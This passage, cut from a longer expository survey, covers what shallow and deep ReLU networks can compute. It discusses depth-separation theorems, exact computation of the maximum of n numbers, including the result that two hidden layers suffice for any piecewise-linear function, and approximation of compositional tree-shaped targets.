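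*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) covers gentle targets that need not be radial, for inputs spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1. One hidden layer can approximate any target with Lipschitz constant L to a root-mean-square error of ε, using a number of units that grows like a power of d when L and ε are fixed. The exponent is of the order of L²/ε², so for L = 1 it is about 16 at ε = ¼ and about 100 at ε = 0.1. The hidden units can be random and frozen before the target is known. Hsu and colleagues prove this by writing the target as a sum of waves and dropping those of high frequency, which are weak when the target is gentle. The number of remaining waves grows like a power of d, and each is a ridge function. They also show that, with frozen random units, some targets need about this many.

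They therefore rule out a gentle target that is hard to approximate when the inputs are evenly spread, but not under every distribution. Combined with a theorem of Malach and colleagues, their bound also implies that gradient descent cannot train a network of any depth to learn a target that one hidden layer cannot approximate even weakly. This holds under certain assumptions about the random initial weights, the size of the network and the number of training steps.

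### A hard target with constant steepness

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (the 2019 paper has the same main title), found a distribution that makes a gentle target hard to approximate. Their target, the inner product modulo 2, takes two lists of d bits. It is 1 if the number of positions where both lists have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, 1101 and 1011 both have a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the count is 2 and the target is 0.

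Two hidden layers can compute this function in the same way as a radial function. The first layer finds the positions where both bits are 1, using max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. The second applies a zigzag to the total that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. Plain parity of d bits would not be a hard target, because it is a zigzag of x₁ + … + x_d and so needs only one hidden layer of about d units.

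In many dimensions the unit ball is small compared with a cube, so the bit lists must shrink by a factor of order √d to fit inside it. This moves lists with different answers close together and makes the target steep. Safran, Reichman and Valiant solve this by adding 2d further inputs, which serve as a tag for each pair of lists. A ball in 2d dimensions has room for 2^(2d) tags at least 0.4 apart. The answer for each pair does not depend on its tag, but the tags separate the inputs enough to keep the target's steepness below a constant. Assigning the tags at random prevents a network from using them to predict the answers. The inputs are spread evenly over tiny cubes around the resulting points.

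Their theorem states that every one-hidden-layer network has a mean-square error above 1/400 on this target unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. They note that their method can raise this bound to nearly 1/16. A network that always outputs ½ has an error of ¼. A network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, 2d in the first and d + 1 in the second, computes the target exactly on all the inputs that occur.

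The proof builds on Hajnal and colleagues' 1993 result that a one-hidden-layer network of perceptrons with bounded weights needs exponentially many units to get every answer right. An approximating network may get some answers wrong, so Safran, Reichman and Valiant first turn it into one that is always right. They scramble each pair of lists without changing the answer, by mixing in random bits, padding the lists and shuffling the positions. A scrambled input looks almost like a random one, on which the network is usually right, so averaging over many scramblings gives the right answer for every input. The copies of the network, one for each scrambling, fit side by side in one hidden layer because flipping and shuffling bits only changes the weights. A small network with a low average error would therefore give a small network that is always right, which contradicts the 1993 result.

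The limit on the weights is mild. A network that needs exponentially large weights would in any case be out of reach of stable gradient descent, which takes exponentially many steps to produce them. The four results compare as follows:

| Result | Target | Inputs | Limit on the weights with one hidden layer | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | about d² thin shells with values +1 and −1 | all of space, heavy tails | none | order d² |
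| Daniely | sin(πd³ x·x′) | pairs of points on the unit sphere | 2ᵈ | order d³ |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | inner product modulo 2, with tags | tiny cubes inside the unit ball | a small exponential in d | constant |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | sin(4π√d \|x\|²) | Gaussian | less than exponential in d | about 8πd at typical inputs |

Together they show that the answer to question 2, about the number of units, is no for one hidden layer on particular targets. The third shows that high dimension alone can make the answer no, though only with an unusual distribution of inputs.

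### One more layer at every depth

For ten years nobody could prove an exponential gap between any two fixed depths if the shallower network already had two hidden layers. In August 2026 Safran did so for every depth at once. The theorem is this:

For every number of hidden layers L and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, there is a target function with values between 0 and 1 that a ReLU network with L + 1 hidden layers and a width of order d⁴ computes exactly. Under some input distribution, every ReLU network with L hidden layers and a width of at most 2ᵈ/(2dL) approximates this target with a mean-square error of at least 1/24.

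By the theorem, a network with a hundred inputs and three hidden layers must be wider than about 2 × 10²⁷, whatever the size of its weights. With a fourth hidden layer, a width on the order of 10⁸ is enough.

The proof extends the folding idea behind the sawtooth, starting with the tent max(0, 1 − |x₁|) on a cube. A network without hidden layers can compute only an affine function, and the best approximation among these, the constant ½, has a mean-square error of 1/12. Each added hidden layer folds 2ᵈ tiny cubes, one near each corner of a larger cube, onto the cube from the previous stage, so the new target contains 2ᵈ small copies of the old one.

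When a shallower network is given the new target, each unit in its first hidden layer has its kink along a flat cut through the input region. On any small cube that no cut crosses, the whole first layer is linear and can be merged with the second. The network therefore behaves there as if it had one fewer hidden layer, and the target on that cube is an exact copy of the previous one, which is already known to be hard for a network of that reduced depth to approximate.

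For this to work, each cut must cross only a few cubes. If the cubes sat exactly at the corners, a single cut could cross half of them. Safran therefore shifts the corners slightly, so that no cut can cross more than d. A first layer of width w then touches at most wd of the 2ᵈ copies. After L rounds the error is at least

(1/12) (1 − wd/2ᵈ)^L,

which is at least 1/24 when w is no more than 2ᵈ/(2dL).

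The shifted cubes stay clear of the cuts only if they are smaller than the region by a factor of about 2 to the power d³, up to a constant in the exponent. When d is 100, 2 to the power d³ has about 300,000 digits. Stretching everything until the target's slope is at most 1 puts all inputs at least that factor away from the origin. Keeping the inputs within the unit ball instead would make the target's slope about that large. Safran's separation between two and three hidden layers for exact computation avoids such large distances and slopes.

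The case L = 1 also answers a question from the 2019 paper by showing that one hidden layer can fail on a bounded region even with unlimited weights. The region in the proof is enormous, though, and whether the same holds for a region of moderate size remains open.

### Why a tamer version would be hard to prove

A threshold circuit is a network in which every input is 0 or 1 and every unit, including the output, is a perceptron. Complexity theorists would like to show that each additional layer makes such circuits exponentially more efficient for some function, but they have proved very little. Hajnal and colleagues separated one hidden layer from two if the weights of the shallower circuit grow no faster than a power of d. It is still an open problem to do this for arbitrary weights, or to separate two hidden layers from any larger fixed number.

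For networks with three or more hidden layers, proving what small circuits cannot compute faces a further obstacle, the natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich discovered. Most known proofs of this kind find a property that most functions have, that no function computed by a small circuit has, and that can be checked efficiently from a function's table of values. Checking for the property would therefore distinguish random functions from those that small circuits compute. But cryptographers believe that there are pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute and which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Small threshold circuits with three hidden layers can compute some candidates for such functions. If the candidates are secure, no proof of the usual kind can establish limits on these circuits.

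Vardi and Shamir connected this problem to ReLU networks in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020). They consider bounded targets and inputs that mostly lie within a distance polynomial in d of the origin and are not too concentrated in any one coordinate. Suppose that, under these conditions, networks with H hidden layers need exponentially many units to approximate a target that a small network with some larger fixed number of layers can approximate. Vardi and Shamir show that threshold circuits with H − 2 hidden layers then also need far more units than deeper circuits for some function. A proof of such a separation for H = 3 would therefore solve the open problem about threshold circuits with one hidden layer and arbitrary weights. A proof for H = 4 would separate threshold circuits with two hidden layers from deeper ones, and for H ≥ 5 the natural-proofs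 barrier would apply.

The restriction on distance matters because the connection relies on converting real inputs into bits. If each coordinate needs only polynomially many distinct values, a small network can compute its binary digits in very few layers. At exponential distances, the network must distinguish exponentially many values, and computing the digits in a few layers takes as large a network as computing a sawtooth function with exponentially many teeth.

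Safran's theorem avoids the barrier because none of its inputs lie within polynomial distance of the origin, though it meets the other conditions. Bringing the inputs that close, with everything else unchanged, would solve problems about circuits that have been open for decades. The exception is a tame separation between two and three hidden layers, which has no known consequences for circuits, and Safran suggests trying that case first.

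## The maximum of several numbers: exact computation

Exact computation, the third of the six questions, requires the network to equal the target at every input, whereas approximation results allow some error and depend on a region or distribution of inputs. ReLU networks compute only piecewise-linear functions, so they can match only piecewise-linear targets exactly. In October 2026 mathematicians proved that two hidden layers, if they are wide enough, can compute every piecewise-linear function. One hidden layer cannot compute even the maximum of three numbers, and most research on exact computation has been about the maximum of n numbers.

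### One hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x, y)

The function max(0, x, y) is 0 where x and y are both negative, x where x is positive and larger than y, and y where y is positive and larger than x. Its graph has three flat pieces, which meet along three creases that end at the origin. One crease runs along the negative y axis, one along the negative x axis, and one along the diagonal x = y where x and y are positive.

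A ReLU unit bends along a whole straight line, and its slope changes by the same amount at every point on that line. If several units share a line, their changes add up, and the total is also constant along it. A one-hidden-layer network therefore bends either everywhere along a line or nowhere on it, except at the isolated points where other lines cross it.

Below the origin, the slope of max(0, x, y) in the x direction jumps from 0 to 1 at the vertical line x = 0. Above the origin, the function equals y near this line, so it does not bend there. No one-hidden-layer ReLU network can bend along only half of a line, however many units it has.

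Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu first proved this in 2017. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, found a gap in their argument. They had assumed that a network bends along each unit's line, but the bends of several units can cancel. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, which has no bend. Adding up the units that share a line, as above, closes the gap.

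One hidden layer can still approximate this function as closely as desired on a bounded region, but over the whole plane, the error of every one-hidden-layer ReLU network is unbounded. Suppose a network N were within ε of the target f everywhere. Multiplying both inputs by a positive number t multiplies f by t, so N(tx, ty)/t would be within ε/t of f(x, y). As t grows, the effect of the biases shrinks to zero, and N(tx, ty)/t approaches the output of a one-hidden-layer network without biases. That network would have to equal f exactly, which is impossible.

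With two hidden layers, four units are enough. The larger of two numbers is max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y), and y itself equals max(0, y) − max(0, −y). The first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, y), h₂ = max(0, −y), h₃ = max(0, x − y),

and the second layer has a single unit, max(0, h₁ − h₂ + h₃). At x = 3 and y = −1 the first layer gives 0, 1 and 4, and the output is 3. The maximum of three numbers is the same problem, since max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃ + max(0, x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₃).

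### Why the maximum is the hardest case

Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise-linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form

± max(A₁(x), …, A_{d+1}(x)),

where each A is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For example, max(|x|, |y|) is the largest of the four functions x, −x, y and −y. It has two inputs, so maxima of three such functions must be enough, and indeed

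max(x, −x, y, −y) = max(x, −x, y) + max(x, −x, −y) − max(x, −x).

At x = 1 and y = 3 this reads 3 = 3 + 1 − 1.

Any network that computes the maximum of d + 1 numbers can therefore be turned into a network for any piecewise-linear function of d inputs, with the same number of hidden layers. The new network contains one copy of the maximum network for each term, side by side, with the affine functions A built into each copy's first layer, and it adds or subtracts the results. It may have to be very wide, since a complicated function may need a very large number of terms.

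### From a tournament to two layers

The obvious way to find the largest of n numbers is a knockout tournament. The first hidden layer compares the numbers in pairs, the second compares the winners, and so on. This takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee pointed out in 2018 that this construction and Wang and Sun's theorem together imply that log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough for every piecewise-linear function of d inputs.

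In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network can find the maximum in fewer layers than the tournament. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved this in 2023 for networks with whole-number weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert then allowed fractional weights and showed that if no weight's denominator is divisible by a prime p, the maximum of n numbers needs at least log_p n hidden layers. For decimal fractions p can be 3, so ten inputs need at least three hidden layers.

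The conjecture is nevertheless false, as Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, showed with five numbers. The tournament needs three hidden layers for these, and they found a formula that needs two:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Here

- Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄),
- R₁₃ = max(Q, x₁ + x₃), and the other R's likewise,
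- P₁ = max(Q, 2x₁, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₄) and P₂ = max(Q, 2x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₂ + x₄),
- P₃ = max(Q, 2x₃, x₃ + x₁, x₃ + x₂) and P₄ = max(Q, 2x₄, x₄ + x₁, x₄ + x₂).

P₁ is the largest of six sums, but computing it takes only two hidden layers. Adding numbers between layers doesn't require another hidden layer, and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) equals the largest of the four sums 2x₁, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₄ and x₃ + x₄. The first layer can produce this number and max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), and the second layer computes the larger of the two. Two hidden layers can compute the other eight terms in a similar way.

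The formula can be checked case by case. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and adding five and subtracting four leaves 2x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other terms cancel in pairs: P₂ with R₂₃, P₃ with R₁₃, P₄ with R₁₄ and Q with R₂₄. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. For example, for the numbers 5, 1, 2, 3 and 0, the P's are 10, 6, 7 and 8, Q is 6, and the R's are 7, 8, 6 and 6. The P's and Q add up to 37 and the R's to 27, so the formula gives (37 − 27)/2 = 5, which is the maximum.

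Bakaev and colleagues used this trick repeatedly to reduce the number of layers for n inputs from log₂ n to about log₃ n. They could not determine whether two layers are enough for six inputs.

In July 2026 a computer search settled that and continued up to twelve inputs. Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, looked for a combination of terms that each take the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they averaged every candidate over all orders. A candidate then only had to be correct for inputs sorted from smallest to largest. For sorted inputs, every pairwise maximum is the later of the two numbers, so only the second layer's comparisons remain. The bends these comparisons introduce have to cancel, and what is left has to equal the last input. These conditions form a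 finite system of linear equations, which the computer solved in exact fractions. The theorem of Averkov and colleagues rules out a solution for ten to twelve inputs that uses only decimal fractions.

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different solutions for five to eight inputs. Their system for eight inputs had 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns, and the one for nine was too large for them to solve. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, later gave a proof for six inputs that needs no computer. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice, the opposite of the 2021 conjecture, but thought a proof was out of reach with current techniques.

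It took about three months. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, proved the following theorem:

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can exactly compute any piecewise-linear function, no matter how many inputs the function has. If the function's coefficients are fractions, the weights can be fractions too.

They gave two proofs and checked one in Lean. They devised the strategy for both, but AI models made large contributions. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, proposed the specific constructions in the proof outlined below and wrote its Lean version. Tallavarjula and Rastegar proved the theorem independently at about the same time.

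### Building a simplex from pyramids

The proof represents functions as polytopes, which are shapes with finitely many corners and flat faces, in any number of dimensions. A polytope's support function gives, for each vector v, the largest value of p·v over all corners p. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the support function at v = (x, y) is max(0, x, y). The maximum of n numbers is the support function of a simplex with n corners, which is a triangle when n = 3 and a tetrahedron when n = 4.

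Adding two support functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, so a triangle plus an upright segment is a prism. Taking the larger of two support functions corresponds to taking the smallest convex shape that contains both shapes. A ReLU unit max(0, w·x) is the support function of the segment from the origin to w, and a sum of such units corresponds to a sum of segments, such as a parallelogram or, in three dimensions, a parallelepiped. A unit in the second layer can join such a shape to a single point to make a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues call these pyramids "paramids". The support function of a paramid is the larger of one weighted sum of the inputs and a sum of pairwise maxima, so two hidden layers can compute it.

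If a flat cut divides a polytope into two pieces, the polytope's support function is the sum of the pieces' support functions minus that of the cut face. Combining these functions requires no extra hidden layer, because the network only has to add and subtract them. The formula for max(|x|, |y|) above is an example, with a square cut along its diagonal into two triangles.

The tetrahedron shows how this helps. A triangular prism splits into a tetrahedron and a pyramid over a parallelogram, which share a triangular face. The tetrahedron is therefore the prism minus the pyramid plus the shared triangle:

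max(0, x, y, z) = [max(0, x, y) + max(0, z)] − max(z, max(x, y) + max(0, z)) + max(x, y, z).

At x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, the right-hand side is 5 − 5 + 3 = 3. It contains one pyramid, and every other term is a maximum of at most three numbers.

For larger n, the aim is still to write the simplex as a combination of pyramids plus lower-dimensional shapes. The lower-dimensional shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which earlier steps have already dealt with.

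Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, centre it at the origin and cut it up according to which coordinates are positive. A triangle enlarged by a factor of three splits into three parallelograms at its corners and three copies of the original triangle between them. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so they count as lower-dimensional and need no further work. For general n, the pieces are n copies of the original simplex and sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

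They then cover the enlarged simplex with n! · 2^(n−2) overlapping pyramids that all have their apex at the centre, and give each pyramid a plus or a minus sign. At a typical point with s positive coordinates, the signs of the pyramids that contain it add up to

(−1)^(s−1) · s! · (n − 1 − s)!

For the triangle, the total is 1 on each parallelogram and −2 on each copy of the triangle. The twelve signed pyramids, which are triangles here, therefore add up to the three parallelograms minus six times the original triangle. Subtracting the parallelograms and dividing by −6 gives the original triangle. For n numbers, the divisor is n! or −n!.

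The division explains how the theorem can be true even though the 2021 conjecture holds for whole-number weights. Averkov and colleagues showed that a network with two hidden layers must have denominators divisible by every prime below √n, and n! is divisible by all of these primes. When n is small, a much smaller divisor is enough. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, proved that two hidden layers with whole-number weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, so the only division needed is halving the output. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that such a network can compute is either 2 or 6 times the maximum.

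### How wide the two layers have to be

For ten inputs the construction uses about 929 million pyramids, before counting any of the lower-dimensional terms. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, simplified it into a network with an explicit formula for its size. For n ≥ 3 numbers, the first hidden layer has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units, mostly comparisons of two inputs. The second has

3^(n−2) · C − n(n − 1) + 2

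units, where C is the sum of

(n choose m) · (m!/2) · (n − m) · m^(n−m−1)

over m from 2 to n − 1. The sum counts diagrams in which m of the inputs form a chain, one input stands apart and the rest hang from the chain like legs, which is why Zimmermann calls the network the Caterpillar Net. The factor 3^(n−2) arises because each of the n − 2 links in such a diagram can become a ReLU unit, become a plain difference of two inputs or drop out.

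The tournament needs three units for each comparison and two to pass on an unpaired number. The widths of the hidden layers compare as follows:

| Numbers compared | Caterpillar Net | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7, 5 | 5, 3 |
| 4 | 11, 314 | 6, 3 |
| 5 | 16, 9,702 | 8, 5, 3 |
| 8 | 37, about 497 million | 12, 6, 3 |

For n numbers, the second layer of the Caterpillar Net grows as 2^(O(n log n)), faster than any exponential with a fixed base. A tournament needs only about 3n units in total.

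These widths are upper bounds, often very loose ones. For four numbers, the tournament has only two hidden layers and uses nine units instead of 325. For five, the formula of Bakaev and colleagues needs at most 21 units in the first layer (eleven for comparisons and ten to pass on the inputs) and 11 in the second. Nobody has shown that a large n requires a huge network.

The proved lower bounds are much smaller. Safran showed that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about n²/8 to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, even if the inputs only range from 0 to 1. For a hundred numbers that is 1,224 units, while the widest layer of the tournament has 150. The proof uses a theorem about graphs to show that if the first layer is too narrow, there are three inputs it never compares. With the other inputs held at suitable values, the first layer's output does not bend as these three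 vary. The second layer would then have to compute their maximum alone, which the crease argument rules out.

Repeating this step gives bounds for deeper networks. When n is large enough, three hidden layers need a width of at least 0.1 n^(4/3), and four need at least 0.1 n^(8/7).

The number of units needed in the first of two hidden layers is now known almost exactly. Zimmermann reports that Shunqi Lu proved a lower bound of roughly n(n − 1)/2 − 4n/3, which is 4,817 for a hundred numbers, and the Caterpillar Net has 5,051. No lower bound that grows with n is known for the second layer, so computing the maximum exactly with two hidden layers could take anything from about n² units to an exponential number. Safran, Reichman and Valiant had shown that two hidden layers with about n² units each can approximate the maximum with as small a mean-square error as desired, using weights that grow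 as the error shrinks.

### A function for which two layers must be exponentially wide

For a different piecewise-linear function, the exponential cost is certain. In *Every Layer Counts*, which also contains the mean-square hierarchy described earlier, Safran proved this theorem about exact computation:

For every d ≥ 3, there is a function of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most 2√d, that a ReLU network computes exactly with three hidden layers of widths of order d⁴, 2d and 1. A network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to equal this function on the cube [−1, 1]^d.

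With a hundred inputs, that is about 6 × 10²⁷ units. The theorem of Brunck and colleagues implies that a network with two hidden layers exists for this function, but nobody could build one that large. The bound applies only to exact computation, so a small network with two hidden layers might still approximate the maximum closely.

The proof uses the obstacle described at the start, but at many points. It begins with the function max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), a peak at the origin that slopes down to zero. The 2^(d−1) points whose last coordinate is 0 and whose other coordinates are each 1/(d − 1) or −1/(d − 1) all lie on the edge of the peak. At each one, creases meet and stop, as they do at the origin for max(0, x, y). No network with one hidden layer can match the function in any neighbourhood of such a point.

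A network with two hidden layers must therefore have a first-layer crease through each of these points. Otherwise the first layer would be linear around the point, and the second would have to produce the corner alone. As in the mean-square hierarchy, Safran uses the additional hidden layer to shift the points slightly, so that no flat crease passes through more than d of them. Each crease needs its own unit, so covering all 2^(d−1) points takes at least 2^(d−1)/d units.

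## A tree of two-variable functions: compositional targets

A tournament finds the largest of eight numbers through seven comparisons, each between two numbers. Putting other functions of two variables in place of the comparisons gives a large class of targets with the same shape:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The functions h₁ to h₄ combine the inputs in pairs, h₅ and h₆ combine the results in pairs, and h₇ combines the last two numbers. With d inputs, where d is a power of two, such a tree has d − 1 functions on log₂ d levels. Researchers call a function compositional if it consists of simple functions of few variables that feed into one another. In *Learning Functions* (2016), Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio showed how a deep network can exploit this structure.

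Their theorem concerns uniform error on the cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and smooth activation functions that are not polynomials. It covers functions with r continuous derivatives whose largest absolute value and largest absolute derivatives add up to at most 1. The theorem is this:

For every such function of d inputs, one hidden layer with on the order of ε^(−d/r) units achieves a uniform error of ε. If the function is a tree and its d − 1 two-variable functions all meet the same condition, a deep network shaped like the tree achieves this error with on the order of (d − 1) ε^(−2/r) units.

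For d = 8, r = 1 and an error of 0.1, the bounds are 10⁸ units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors. For sixteen inputs, they are 10¹⁶ and 1,500. The deep network for eight inputs consists of seven small networks arranged in a tree, each with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, so it has three hidden layers of 400, 200 and 100 units. The exponent in its bound contains 2 instead of d because each small network has only two inputs.

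The gap narrows as the target function becomes smoother. For eight inputs and two derivatives, the estimates are 10,000 units for the shallow network and 70 for the deep one. With eight derivatives they are 10 and 12, so which network is smaller depends on the constants the estimates omit.

### How errors pass up the tree

Suppose each small network is within δ of its own two-variable function everywhere. On the lowest level the error is then at most δ.

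On the second level, error comes from two sources. The small network that replaces h₅ receives two inputs that may each be wrong by up to δ, and it only approximates h₅. By the condition on the derivatives, the slopes of h₅ in its two directions add up to at most 1, so shifting both inputs by at most δ changes its value by at most δ. The small network's approximation adds at most another δ, so the total error is at most 2δ. By the same reasoning, the error on the third level is at most 3δ.

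For example, the slopes of uv/2 add up to at most 1 on the square. At u = 0.8 and v = 0.6 its value is 0.24. If both inputs are too large by 0.01, the value becomes 0.247, an error of 0.007.

For a final error of 0.1, each small network therefore needs an error of 0.1/3. With r = 1, this takes about 900 units per network instead of 100, which raises the total from 700 to 6,300. A tree with 1,024 inputs has only ten levels, so each small network needs to be ten times as accurate as the whole tree.

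Steeper functions pass on more of the error. The slopes of uv add up to as much as 2, so in a tree of multiplications the error grows from δ to 3δ to 7δ, and in general to about (d − 1)δ. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) shows that with L levels of functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most K, the final error is at most δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)). The error stays manageable in a balanced tree because there are few levels, but it can grow exponentially in a long chain such as the sawtooth, where every layer doubles it.

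The argument requires uniform error because a small network on the second level could have a tiny mean-square error and still be badly wrong in one narrow strip. If the functions below it send most of their outputs into that strip, the whole network fails. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) points out that uniform error also makes the result independent of the distribution of inputs.

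They extend the theorem to ReLU units and to other arrangements of small functions, where one result may feed into several later functions. The number of units each small function contributes depends on its own number of inputs and smoothness. The function |x² − y²| has only two inputs, but it still gains from a second hidden layer. To reach an error of ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε² units when treated as a general function with limited steepness, but only 1/ε when treated as a smooth polynomial followed by an absolute value. For an error of 0.01, those are on the order of 10,000 and 100 units.

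Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have a similar structure, because each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below. They usually also apply the same weights to every patch. To test whether the local connections or the shared weights matter more, Poggio and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, one with shared weights and one without, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Both did clearly better than fully connected networks with one or four hidden layers. So on this task the local connections helped more than the sharing, and depth without local connections was not enough to match them.

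### Is every tree hard for one hidden layer?

In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun claimed that most functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one. The theorem of Mhaskar and colleagues does not show this, although they wrote that it settled Bengio's conjecture. The 10⁸ units are a worst case over all functions of eight inputs with the required smoothness. Trees are a small part of that class, so the function that needs 10⁸ units may not be a tree. Mhaskar and colleagues conceded that the lower bound guarantees only that some hard function exists, and that this function could be "unreasonably pathological".

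Some trees don't need a deep network. The sum x₁ + … + x₈ is a tree of seven additions, but one hidden layer with two ReLU units computes it exactly. Poggio and colleagues call addition trivial for this reason and treat multiplication as the typical compositional function.

But even for the product of eight numbers, the worst case is far too pessimistic. With two inputs and a smooth activation function s,

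s(b + h(x + y)) − s(b + h(x − y)) − s(b + h(−x + y)) + s(b + h(−x − y))

is close to 4h² s″(b) xy when h is small, so four units can multiply two numbers. The same pattern works for eight numbers in a single layer: take one unit for each of the 256 choices of signs in ±x₁ ± … ± x₈, and give it the product of its signs as its output weight. All terms of degree below eight cancel, and what remains is approximately a known multiple of the product. One hidden layer therefore needs at most 256 units, not 10⁸, although the output weights grow like 1/h⁸. A tree of multiplications needs 28.

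For a hundred inputs, this method takes 2¹⁰⁰ units in one layer and 396 in a tree. That doesn't rule out a one-layer network with far fewer units. Poggio and colleagues treated an exponential lower bound for the product as a conjecture and mentioned a proof that others had sketched. In the 2025 proof, Poggio states the bound for the eight-input product without deriving it.

Two other arguments in the 2016 review are weaker than they look. The first concerns parity, the product of inputs that are each −1 or 1. Poggio and colleagues cite a theorem of Johan Håstad to claim that a shallow network needs exponentially more units than a deep one to compute it. But Håstad's theorem is about circuits of AND and OR gates, and one hidden layer of about d ReLU units can compute the parity of d inputs. The second argument is a lower bound for functions that apply a smooth function of one variable to a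 smooth function of many. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 23 units in one hidden layer, constants aside, while the corresponding upper bound for the deep network is about 100, so the two bounds do not show any advantage for depth.

How error is measured also matters. Every tree that meets the theorem's condition has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the theorem of Hsu and colleagues rules out exponential hardness for these trees if the inputs are spread evenly over the cube and the mean-square error is fixed.

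However, one hidden layer does need exponentially many units or exponentially large weights for some steeper trees, while two layers do not. The proofs described earlier show this for the radial sine of Bortolotto and colleagues and for the inner product modulo 2. So the qualitative claim holds for particular trees, but the comparison of 10⁸ with 700 does not prove it.

### A product that only depth can compute exactly

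The lower bound by Krishnan and Mossel, mentioned with the sawtooth, concerns one composed target, the product map, and holds for weights of any size. The product map has n inputs, each 0 or 1. It assigns the square root of a prime to each input (√2 to the first, √3 to the second, √5 to the third and so on) and multiplies the roots of the inputs that are 1. For the input (1, 0, 1), the value is √2 × √5 = √10, or about 3.16.

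The map is a chain of two-variable functions, each of which takes the running product a and the next bit x. If p is the prime for that bit and M is a number larger than any product that can occur, then

max(0, a − Mx) + max(0, a√p − M(1 − x))

equals a when x = 0 and a√p when x = 1, because the large number M switches off one of the two units. Repeating this for every bit takes n hidden layers of two units each, provided that each layer can take its bit directly from the input. Otherwise further units have to pass the remaining bits along.

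The lower bound comes from counting paths. For a given input, each ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum unchanged or outputs zero. The network's output is therefore a sum over paths that lead from an input or a bias to the output. A path contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units pass on their sums and it starts at a bias or at a bit that is 1, and nothing otherwise. These products are the same for every input, so all 2ⁿ outputs are sums of numbers from one fixed list, with one entry per path.

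The square roots make a short list impossible. For three bits the outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. Abram Besicovitch proved in 1940 that no such root is a sum of the others multiplied by fractions. Because the 2ⁿ outputs are independent in this sense, they cannot all be sums of fractional multiples of fewer than 2ⁿ numbers, just as three independent directions cannot all lie in one plane. A network of width w and depth r, or r − 1 hidden layers, has on the order of wʳ paths if w is at least n. It can therefore compute the map exactly only if wʳ is at least of order 2ⁿ.

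For a hundred bits, counting the paths shows that a network needs at least about 10²⁸ units with one hidden layer, 10¹⁴ per layer with two, or 650 per layer with ten. Safran notes that the bound gives almost no information about the effect of removing a single layer from the deep network, and that it does not separate any two fixed depths.

The result also holds only for exact computation. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the selected roots, so the product map is the exponential of a weighted sum of the bits. That makes it a ridge function, the easiest kind of target for one hidden layer. For a hundred bits, the weighted sum lies between 0 and about 253, and roughly 900 straight pieces approximate the exponential to within 1% on that range. One hidden layer can therefore approximate all 2¹⁰⁰ values to within 1% with about 900 ReLU units, but it needs at least 10²⁸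 to compute them exactly.

A more robust version of this result would be hard to prove for the same reason as the tamer depth separations. Krishnan and Mossel show that proving a similar result for yes-or-no outputs and weights with a moderate number of digits would also solve an open problem about threshold circuits.

### Are all practical functions compositional?

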